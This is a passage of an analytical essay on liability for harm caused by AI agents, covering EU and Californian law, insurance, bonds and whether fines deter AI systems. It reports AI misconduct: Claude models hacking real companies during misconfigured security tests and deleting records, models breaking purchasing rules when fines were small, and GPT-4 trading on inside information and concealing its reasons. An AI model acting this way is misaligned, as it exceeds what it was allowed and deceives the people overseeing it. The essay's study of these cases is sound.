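A business that puts its own brand on the robot also counts as its manufacturer, and so does one that builds robots for its own use. If two businesses are liable, she can collect the full amount from either.

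Several provisions of the Directive would make it hard to shift liability to an AI person. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the harm, which weakens the argument that the agent's independent choice should relieve the manufacturer. Neither a contract nor national law may exclude or limit the liability. Member states also can't adopt a lower level of protection, so a state could not release manufacturers from liability by making their AI systems legal persons. The EU could do so by amending the Directive.

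European Union lawmakers also say in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may be important for AI, because even experts struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does. Finland will not allow the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

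Courts can also help victims prove their case by ordering the developer to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the cyclist only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive binds governments, and victims generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.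 In a state that misses the deadline, the cyclist would have to rely on older law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

### Lost money and the withdrawn directive

The Directive protects only human beings, and only against injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used solely for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would have fallen outside it because the chatbot caused him only financial loss. *Agents IA* (2026), from the news site ActuIA, contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Strict product liability would not change that practice, so where the harm is financial, a company can already shift much of the risk by contract without any AI being a legal person.

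The Directive also does not cover most businesses that merely use an AI system. A courier firm that buys finished robots is not their manufacturer, so the cyclist would have to sue it under national law and would usually have to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

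The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Baeyaert attributes this to a lack of agreement among member states and resistance from companies. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act works through safety duties and fines, not compensation, so that answer is fair only if the aim is to prevent harm.

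### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has dealt with the argument about independent choice more directly. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some developers had tried that defense, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

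The rule doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and they can point to the fault of "any other person or entity".

That last exception is harmless while AI systems are tools, but it could become a serious loophole if they became legal persons. In a Californian negligence case, each defendant is normally liable for all of the victim's financial losses but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Say a robot injures a cyclist, who has $400,000 of medical bills, and a jury awards her another $600,000 for pain and suffering. Today a deployer that is the only party at fault pays the full $1 million. If the robot's AI agent were a legal person and the jury put 80 per cent of the fault on it, the deployer would owe $400,000 plus a fifth of $600,000, or $520,000. The cyclist would have to collect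 the other $480,000 from the agent.

A court might refuse to let the deployer do this, reasoning that it is the forbidden defence under another name. Or it might treat the deployer as the agent's employer and make the deployer pay everything. California could avoid this uncertainty by adding a few words to the exception to exclude AI systems.

### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

American product liability law is less settled. In the Character.AI case, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the boy's mother could bring product claims over defects in the app's design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling came before any trial, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it is a useful but weak precedent.

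OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new complaints that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed against the company in October 2026. The claims in all these suits are allegations, and they don't yet show what courts will accept.

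Europe has a similar problem, because the Directive treats software as a product but not information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the software had malfunctioned or merely supplied false information.

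This uncertainty matters less for AI systems that take actions. When a robot hits a cyclist or an agent deletes someone's photographs, the harm comes from running the software and doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing its output.

### Who would pay for Claude's break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which another firm had built, was misconfigured and still connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied the company's user data and deleted records.

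Suppose it cost that company $2 million to restore the records and deal with its users. Today it could sue Anthropic, which developed and used the model, and the firm that built the test. The company has a good argument that both were careless. Anthropic ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking, and the instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack. It is easy to foresee that a model told to break into a computer will break into one it can reach. In California, Anthropic couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defense, though it could blame the other firm for the misconfiguration.

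The claim could fail. Courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they may disagree about whether deleted records count as damaged property. American anti-hacking law lets victims sue only over deliberate access, and Anthropic didn't mean its model to leave the test.

Europe's new Directive would not help such a company even if the same thing happened in 2027, because the company isn't a human being and it used its records for work. Its users could claim for deleted personal files, but Anthropic might reply that a model still being tested was not yet on the market or in service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy group, told Jahangir (2026) in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the incidents had pointed to legal gaps that leave people and businesses not fully protected from such experiments.

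Now suppose the agent were a separate legal person with $50,000, a generous sum for an unreleased model. The table assumes that the company wins and a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the agent, 25 per cent to Anthropic and 15 per cent to the testing firm.

| Rule | Anthropic and the testing firm owe | The company can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Today: the agent is a tool | $2 million | $2 million |
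| Agent added, and each defendant owes the full loss | $2 million | $2 million |
| Agent added, and each defendant owes only its share | $800,000 | $850,000 |
| Agent replaces the others | Nothing | $50,000 |

In the third row, no one has been released from liability, but the company still loses more than half its money. Several American states, including Arizona, usually make each defendant pay only its own share. In those states, a law that only added AI persons as defendants would shift part of the existing defendants' liability to the AI persons, even if its sponsors didn't intend that.

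In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. That finding is now evidence against Anthropic, which trained the models. If Claude were a legal person, it would also be evidence against Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer could cite it to shift blame away from the company. The hacked company's lawyer could still cite it against Anthropic, because a developer that releases a reckless agent into a badly sealed test has itself been careless. A jury might reasonably split the blame in many ways, but any damages it assigned to Claude beyond the first $50,000 would go unpaid.

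If Claude deliberately hacked the company, personhood might also help the company by making Anthropic vicariously liable. The company would still have to prove what Claude intended. Anthropic says its claims in July about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

Politicians are mostly moving towards more liability for developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

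### Models that anyone can download

The argument so far assumes that courts can find the developer and that the developer has money. Both assumptions may be wrong for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Suppose a two-person firm with £20,000 downloads one from a foreign developer, adapts it and sells it as an agent, which then wipes a customer's family photographs and financial records.

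The developer may not be liable, because the European Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for its defects. The exemption doesn't cover every free model, because some licences restrict what users may do, and a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may well be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide which models qualify.

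Even if the foreign developer is liable, the victim may not be able to collect from it. For physical goods, the Directive makes the importer pay instead, but a model that a customer downloads directly may have no importer. Sites that only host free software are usually exempt. That leaves the two-person firm, which counts as a manufacturer because it sold the agent, but it has only £20,000.

English negligence law may not help much either. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A developer can also truthfully argue that it couldn't monitor how people used a downloaded model or switch it off. Researchers at Harvard compare models that thousands of people copy and modify to foxes in medieval England, which nobody owned and people mostly tolerated. Farrar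 (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the creators of such models could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

Making the agent liable in place of the existing defendants does the victim little extra harm here, because there is hardly anyone else worth suing. If the agent had £5,000 of its own, the victim might even be slightly better off. But many large companies can run open-weight models too. When a bank or hospital does so, it is the only defendant that can pay, and a law that moved its liability to the agent would leave the victim with no other good claim.

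### What evidence would settle it

Whether developers and deployers would still be liable depends largely on the text of the personhood law. It should state that claims against them continue as if the AI were not a person, that the AI remains a product, and that any fault a court assigns to the AI counts as the deployer's or developer's when the court divides damages. If a bill's sponsors refuse to include such a clause, critics who say the bill is meant to shield companies from liability are probably right.

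Court decisions would settle the rest. The most useful would come from a case where an agent did something nobody intended and its developer claimed that the defect was undiscoverable. If European courts usually accept that defence, the Directive is a weaker barrier than it looks. If a country creates AI persons, researchers should compare who pays settlements there before and after the change. A fall in the share paid by developers and deployers, with no matching rise in what AI entities pay, would show that AI entities had replaced them as defendants instead of joining them.

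## Can an AI system be deterred?

Making AI entities liable in place of developers would be easier to defend if the threat of losing money made AI systems more careful. Kurki's share-trading AI, which weighs the profit from insider trading against the likely fine, shows that deterrence doesn't require feelings. But the example takes several things for granted. A penalty can deter an AI system only if:

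- the system values something that a court can take away
- it foresees that the court might take it
- it can change what it does
- it will still be the same agent when the penalty falls, or cares about whatever replaces it.

### Something to lose

As Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents*, AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. *How to Count AIs* answers that an agent doesn't need to value money for its own sake. For example, an agent that wants to organise a poetry reading needs money and computing power, so losing either would hinder it. This argument is fair for an agent that runs for years and pays its own bills, but much weaker for one hired for an afternoon, which will finish its task long before any fine is imposed.

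The law could make money matter more to AI systems. One option that Leibo and colleagues mention is to make each system pay for its computing from a bank account, so that it stops running when the account is empty. If a system spends £50 a day on computing, a £5,000 fine would take away 100 days of operation, unless its owner tops up the account.

An AI system that knows the law well can still fail to foresee a fine if it thinks it is in a simulation. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, they gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real.

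Some harm is also beyond the system's control. A threat might make a delivery robot drive more slowly, but it can't stop the robot from mistaking a cyclist for a shadow, an error that usually only the developer can fix.

### Copies, resets and replacements

*How to Count AIs* explains the problem of identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so a court has to punish Betty herself. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, and a court has to punish both twins to deter them.

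A court may not know whether copies of an AI system share a goal. If each copy cares only about its own tasks, fining one won't deter the others. If they share a goal, they can sacrifice one copy while the rest keep pursuing it. Leibo and colleagues say that AI agents lack the "identity friction" that makes it possible to hold humans accountable.

Delay makes an AI system harder to deter. A lawsuit over a fire may take three years, and by then the operator may have reset the system, retrained it or replaced it with a competitor's. If the system has lost its memory of the fire, it can't learn from being fined.

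Deterrence depends on what the system expects when it acts. If its goal is the company's long-term profit, even a fine that would arrive after it has been replaced can deter it, much as a director close to retirement may care about what happens to the firm. The operator has a lot of influence over this because it writes the system's instructions. An owner who expects someone else to bear the losses could tell the system to ignore those losses.

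### Why fines work on companies

A fine gives the people who own and run a company reasons to change what it does, because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their bonuses or jobs. If an AI system runs the company but humans own it, the shareholders can still give the software new instructions. An AI-run company with no members has neither shareholders nor human managers, so whether a fine deters it depends on how the software responds.

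*How to Count AIs* suggests that competition would help, because entities that waste their resources, including by paying damages, would go bankrupt and leave better-run ones behind. This could work well for frequent, small harms, but it would work poorly for rare disasters. For example, the entities with £1 million that run delivery robots each have a 2 per cent chance a year of a fire that bankrupts them if they take no precautions. After ten years, about 82 in every 100 careless entities would still be trading, compared with 90 in every 100 careful ones. Each careless survivor would also have saved £600,000 on precautions, which it could have used to undercut its careful competitors.

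### Which penalty moves whom

Courts and regulators could impose several penalties on an AI entity, but most would deter its owner more than the system itself.

| Penalty | Would it move the AI system? | Would it move the owner? | Would it move the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Yes, if it needs the money or protects its owner's | Yes, up to what she put in | Hardly, unless customers leave |
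| Seizure of assets | Yes, if it can't easily replace them | Yes, up to what she put in | Hardly |
| Suspension | Yes, if delay harms its goal | Yes, through lost income | Only if the order covers every copy of the model |
| Deletion of one copy | Only if no other copy will pursue its goal | Hardly, if she can install another | Hardly |
| Loss of permission to operate | Yes, if its goal depends on trading | Yes, unless she can start again under another name | Only if the ban covers the model |

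When one copy of an AI model is deleted, its owner may lose only an afternoon's work. A ban on the model is a far more serious penalty for its developer. If 1,000 businesses each pay £30,000 a year to use the model, a one-month ban could cost the developer £2.5 million in fees. It would also stop up to 999 businesses that had harmed nobody from using the model, so a regulator would need a good reason to order it.

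Some scholars want penalties designed for AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor suggest "a new punitive regime, separate from criminal law" to deter AI agents, and adds that punishing an AI may not be feasible. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) recounts that Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing an AI might deter developers from building similar products, but think the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. They would rather make a designated person liable for the AI's crimes. That seems right, because if the aim is to deter developers, a court can fine them directly.

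### Twelve models and a toner order

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on fines so far. The experiment put twelve language models in charge of buying toner for an imaginary company. A state regulation required an environmentally certified supplier for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 for better toner and faster delivery. Obeying the rule cost the company at least $2,400 extra.

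When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34 per cent of the time and its Gemma 4 only 48 per cent. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, Gemini again obeyed every time.

Gemini behaved as if only cost mattered. Okamoto and colleagues treat an "unlikely" audit as a one-in-five chance, so the small fine would cost $480 on average, much less than the $2,400 saved. Mentioning the fine seems to have made it a price for breaking the rule. The researchers compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. But five of the twelve models still obeyed the rule every time.

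News that another company had been fined sometimes worked better than a direct threat. When the instructions described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time. That rose to 92 per cent when the researchers added that a similar company had been caught and fined. With the same neutral wording and small fine, an employee's claim that the purchase was urgent cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models.

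These results show that penalties can change what some AI agents do, but the fine fell on the company, and the agent had no money to lose. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent protects its employer's money, which is closer to deterring a deployer than to deterring an AI person. The researchers ran each combination only 25 times, so the individual percentages are rough. Other models may also behave differently.

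Agents that respond to the chance of detection may also learn to hide their violations. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96 per cent of violations came with an explanation that mentioned the rule. But they also cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure from its manager, traded shares on inside information and then hid its reasons.

### A town with a persistent offender

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested penalties that fell on the agents themselves. They ran a simulated town of ten agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. Crime brought rewards such as Influence, a score that raised an agent's pay. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and an agent lost Influence if a report against it was proved.

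The researchers compared two kinds of proof over five pairs of runs, each lasting two simulated days. When proof depended on witnesses, 42 per cent of reports succeeded and the agents committed 154 crimes. When the town kept a signed record of every action, 92 per cent of reports succeeded and they committed 118.

The penalties did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, the shortest gap possible because each agent acted only once an hour. In an earlier round, where agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, the towns with penalties had more crime than those without.

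This is weak evidence against deterrence. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The expected penalty was also smaller than the gain. An act of intimidation gained 80 Influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. The researchers' rough estimate of the expected penalty was about 69 with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, so an agent that cared only about Influence would have carried on.

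The results for the other nine agents are more encouraging. These agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 with the signed record. But the instructions also told agents in the signed-record group that every reported crime would be proved, and that statement alone may have been enough to cause the drop. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, a study in which harsher perceived punishments reduced simulated crime.

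Blocking crimes in advance worked much better. No crimes occurred when software refused every attempt. The researchers designed that software, so they have an interest in the result, but they registered their hypotheses beforehand and published the data. For many AI agents, a spending limit they can't override will probably prevent more harm than a fine for overspending.

Other tests measure how often agents break the law, but not whether a penalty would stop them. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents ordinary requests and checks whether they respond lawfully across six areas of EU law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to prioritize finishing a task over staying within legal limits. None of these experiments gave an AI system its own property that a real court could take, so there is still almost no direct evidence about the kind of deterrence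 that AI personhood is meant to provide.

### Shops run by AI

Trials with real money come closer to an AI-run company. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. It was told that it owned the business and that "you go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0" (quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*). According to The Decoder, it still lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

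In the second phase, the shop moved to newer Claude models, gained customer-tracking software, and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic reports that the shop's business improved a great deal, though a wide gap remained between being capable and being "completely robust". The Decoder adds that the shop was still prone to legal mistakes and manipulation. Better models and tools probably explain the improvement, since the threat of bankruptcy existed from the start.

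*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 such trials had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

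These shops provide little evidence about deterrence, because nobody varied the penalty to see the effect. Luna also didn't bear the legal risk. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* explains that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop assistants and guarantees their wages. If Luna failed to pay them, they would have a claim against Andon Labs.

### Could a court switch off an AI person?

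The penalties a court could use depend partly on what kind of legal person the AI system is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, from natural persons, who have what the United Nations calls legal identity. That identity comes with basic rights, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

One argument for AI personhood is that treating every future AI system as an object would make the law increasingly incoherent. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but neither is possible if the robot is legally an object. The proposed alternative is to treat some suitably advanced and clearly distinct systems as persons. Most liability proposals need only fictional personhood, which a legislature could dissolve like a company, whereas deleting a system with legal identity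 would be much more serious.

Alexander and Simon consider that harder case under American law in their 2026 paper. They think it would be lawful to shut the system down reversibly, by storing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its current state, then holding regular safety reviews to decide whether to restart it. They don't think today's language models qualify for natural personhood, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

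The newsletter Future of Citizenship compares a mandatory shut-off with jailing people. The comparison works for legal procedure but not for deterrence. A prisoner loses years of life, while a suspended AI system can restart exactly where it stopped and loses only the opportunities it missed. Reversible suspension therefore protects people well but is probably a weak threat. This weakness may be an advantage, because in Salib and Goldstein's model an AI system that expects to be destroyed has a reason to attack first.

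### Training instead of punishment

Deterrence matters less if developers can train AI systems to obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers an AI that knows every financial regulation and aims for the highest legal profit. Such an AI might find loopholes that no human would notice, so courts couldn't punish it for using them. The alternative is an AI that treats the law as binding on itself. Researchers don't yet know whether they can build one, partly because AI systems often learn to pass a test without acquiring the quality it is supposed to measure.

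Training can change behaviour, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a British government security test in which an AI model had carried out an unauthorised attack. The original model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In the toner experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS obeyed the rule at least 96 per cent of the time in four quite different combinations of wording and fine. But it broke the rule when an employee mentioned a deadline, so it did not obey reliably.

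This is a good reason to keep developers liable, since they choose how to train the model and when to release it. Deployers should stay liable too, because they write instructions like Anchor's and decide what the agent can do without approval. Moving liability to the AI system would weaken the financial reason for developers and deployers to make these decisions well.

*How to Count AIs* objects that holding people liable isn't enough. Walmart can't foresee every crime its employees might commit, so the law punishes the employees as well, and AI agents will also do things that nobody could reasonably have predicted. But a developer can retrain a model and test thousands of copies of it before releasing it, which Walmart can't do with its employees. Strict liability would make the developer pay even for harm it couldn't foresee, which gives it a reason to look harder for risks. Penalties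 for the AI system could be a useful addition, especially when its owner has disappeared, but there isn't enough evidence yet to rely on them instead of holding people liable.

### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could give one group of copies of the same agent a budget, which each copy could spend on its own long-term goal, and fine them from that budget for breaking a rule. A second group would face the same fine, taken from their owner's money, and a third would have the rule but no fine. The fine would have to be larger than what an agent gained by breaking the rule. If the first group broke the rule least, across several models and without instructions to seek conflict, that would be good evidence that owning assets makes AI systems more careful.

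The next step would be to reset, copy or retrain the agents halfway through the experiment. If the fines stopped working, courts could not rely on them in practice, because operators routinely do all three. The experiment should also include agents whose developers had trained them to follow the rule. If training prevented most violations and fines prevented few others, the case for making AI systems liable would have to be that it compensates victims.

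## Insurance, minimum capital and compensation funds

There is little evidence yet that penalties make AI systems careful. A legislature could also increase the money available to compensate people harmed by an AI entity. It could require the entity to hold more assets, buy insurance or post a bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the entity doesn't. It could also set up a fund for victims who have nobody else to claim from. Governments already impose rules like these on drivers, oil producers and nuclear power stations, with mixed results.

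### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

In the earlier example, an entity with £1 million runs delivery robots that could cause a £10 million fire. Precautions costing £60,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a fire from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but under strict liability they are worth buying only for an entity with at least £6 million. The table compares the effects of different rules.

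| Rule | Takes care? | Chance of fire each year | Victims get after a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2% | £1 million |
| At least £6 million in assets | Yes, if the owner adds £5 million | 1% | £6 million |
| £10 million of insurance; the insurer can check precautions | Yes | 1% | £10 million |
| £10 million of insurance; the insurer can't check | No | 2% | £10 million |

A minimum asset rule works mainly by keeping parties with too few assets out of an activity. Shavell showed in 2005 that this is useful because those parties have the least reason to be careful. But the rule also excludes some poor parties whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is lower than the possible harm. Someone with £9.9 million who could do £10 million of damage already behaves almost as well as she should, so excluding her would achieve little.

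That result assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, looked at care that makes accidents smaller, and found that banning judgment-proof parties completely could be best. Many precautions for AI agents, such as spending limits, make accidents smaller.

Idle capital is also expensive. If the owner's investors want an 8 per cent return and safe bonds pay 4 per cent, keeping an extra £5 million in bonds costs her £200,000 a year, twice the expected harm from a careful fleet.

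Insurance requires much less money up front. If the insurer can check the batteries, it charges the entity £200,000 a year without the precautions and £100,000 with them. The entity therefore spends £60,000 on the precautions to save £100,000 in premiums, as a firm with £10 million of its own would.

If the insurer can't check whether the entity takes precautions, it charges £200,000 either way. The victims of a fire are paid in full, but there are as many fires as before. Letting the entity count its own £1 million towards the £10 million hardly helps. After paying the premium, the entity has about £820,000 left to lose, so precautions save it £8,200 a year, less than the £10,000 they saved it without insurance. The higher premium can also close a useful business. A fleet that earns £180,000 a year is worth running with precautions, because it then costs society £160,000, but it can't afford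 a £200,000 premium.

Shavell adds that firms, unlike most individuals, can borrow against future profits to pay a premium. Requiring full cover therefore shouldn't exclude worthwhile firms, as long as insurers can observe how much care firms take. He is less keen on requiring cover when the only people at risk are the firm's own customers, who can consider the danger before they buy. The case for compulsory cover is strongest when the people at risk are strangers, such as the cyclist.

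### What happened to oil producers in Texas

Oil and gas producers have to plug their wells when they finish with them, but a small producer can go bankrupt and leave the state to plug them. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or equivalent security. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure what happens when it becomes harder for firms to avoid liability through bankruptcy.

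The rule applied to each producer when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose a late one to delay the cost. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that had to post a bond with similar firms that did not have to yet.

The bond rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from what would otherwise have been about 10 per cent, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Among the smallest fifth of producers, which had oil and gas revenue below about $27,000 a year, about 28 per cent left, up from about 17 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 per cent.

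The environment improved a good deal:

- The number of wells abandoned by departing firms, relative to the number of sites they had operated, fell by 65 per cent.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 per cent.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

The blowout figures are the least certain because they come from statewide totals, and Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. But the overall pattern is convincing, and little production was lost. Output at the smallest 80 per cent of firms fell by about 5 per cent, and most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records.

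The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums by looking at whether a driller could pay for environmental damage and how safely it had operated. This did much to drive out the small drillers with the worst records. Insurers would find it harder to tell safe AI entities from risky ones, because a new company has no record. They would have to look at the owner's other companies and at how the same model had behaved elsewhere.

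A bond also loses value if its amount doesn't keep up with costs. Plugging an abandoned well in Texas cost $23,807 on average in 2016 and $55,629 in 2026, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. A $25,000 bond, a common size for small producers, would have paid to plug an average well in 2016 but would cover less than half the cost now. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study that found large companies in four states, including Texas, still pass their worst wells to firms with less money, and linked this practice to greater environmental risk.

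Some firms can't get a bond at all. M&K Oil, a small Wyoming producer, tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond but found no provider and had to put up the cash itself, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). Wyoming has since set up a pool to provide bonds. If a law required AI entities to buy insurance, some might likewise find no one willing to sell it to them.

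### Can an AI entity buy insurance?

When a business injures a stranger, its general liability insurance usually pays. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from these policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. Ross (2026) of S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to let them limit AI claims.

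Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", a phrase quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It is unclear whether this definition covers a delivery robot. The software that spots cyclists may not create content, but a language model that plans the route and writes the robot's instructions does. After an accident, the insurer and the company could spend years arguing about which of the two systems caused it.

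In July 2026 Verisk didn't know how many insurers were using its clauses. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked their cover. Many other policies don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

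AI may be insurable even though some policies exclude it. Joe Lam of Verisk told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an insurer might refuse a client altogether, and a lawyer in the same article expected some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium. Several new firms already sell specialist policies. By early 2026 Armilla was advertising cover of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. Limits like these would cover one fire, but not a shared defect that did £10 million of harm at each of twelve companies.

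Whether these policies would make anyone more careful depends on what the insurer can see. Testudo, a start-up that came through a Lloyd's of London programme, told Ross that it can give a quote within an hour from broad facts about the client's business, its use of AI and its model provider. Those facts would let Testudo charge more for a model with a bad record, but they don't show whether the client tests its agents properly. Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That would make it close to Shavell's insurer that can observe care. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, so it would need larger insurers behind it to cover serious accidents.

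Insurers also have little to base their prices on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells risk evidence to insurers, that standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim, but if the figure is even roughly right, the safeguards that insurers already know how to inspect are mostly unsuited to AI risks.

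### Funds for victims with nobody to claim from

Compulsory insurance always leaves some victims without an insurer to pay them. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund would suit the ownerless agents that Leibo and colleagues worry about, because the victim wouldn't have to find an owner or wait for a court to seize the agent's account. It could also compensate victims at lower cost than lawsuits do. In one American study that Shavell cites, victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid, and lawyers took much of the rest.

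A compensation fund doesn't make uninsured AI agents more careful, and it makes careful businesses pay for the damage those agents cause. Financing the fund with a levy on companies that sell models and computing power would at least charge businesses that can cut off those agents' access.

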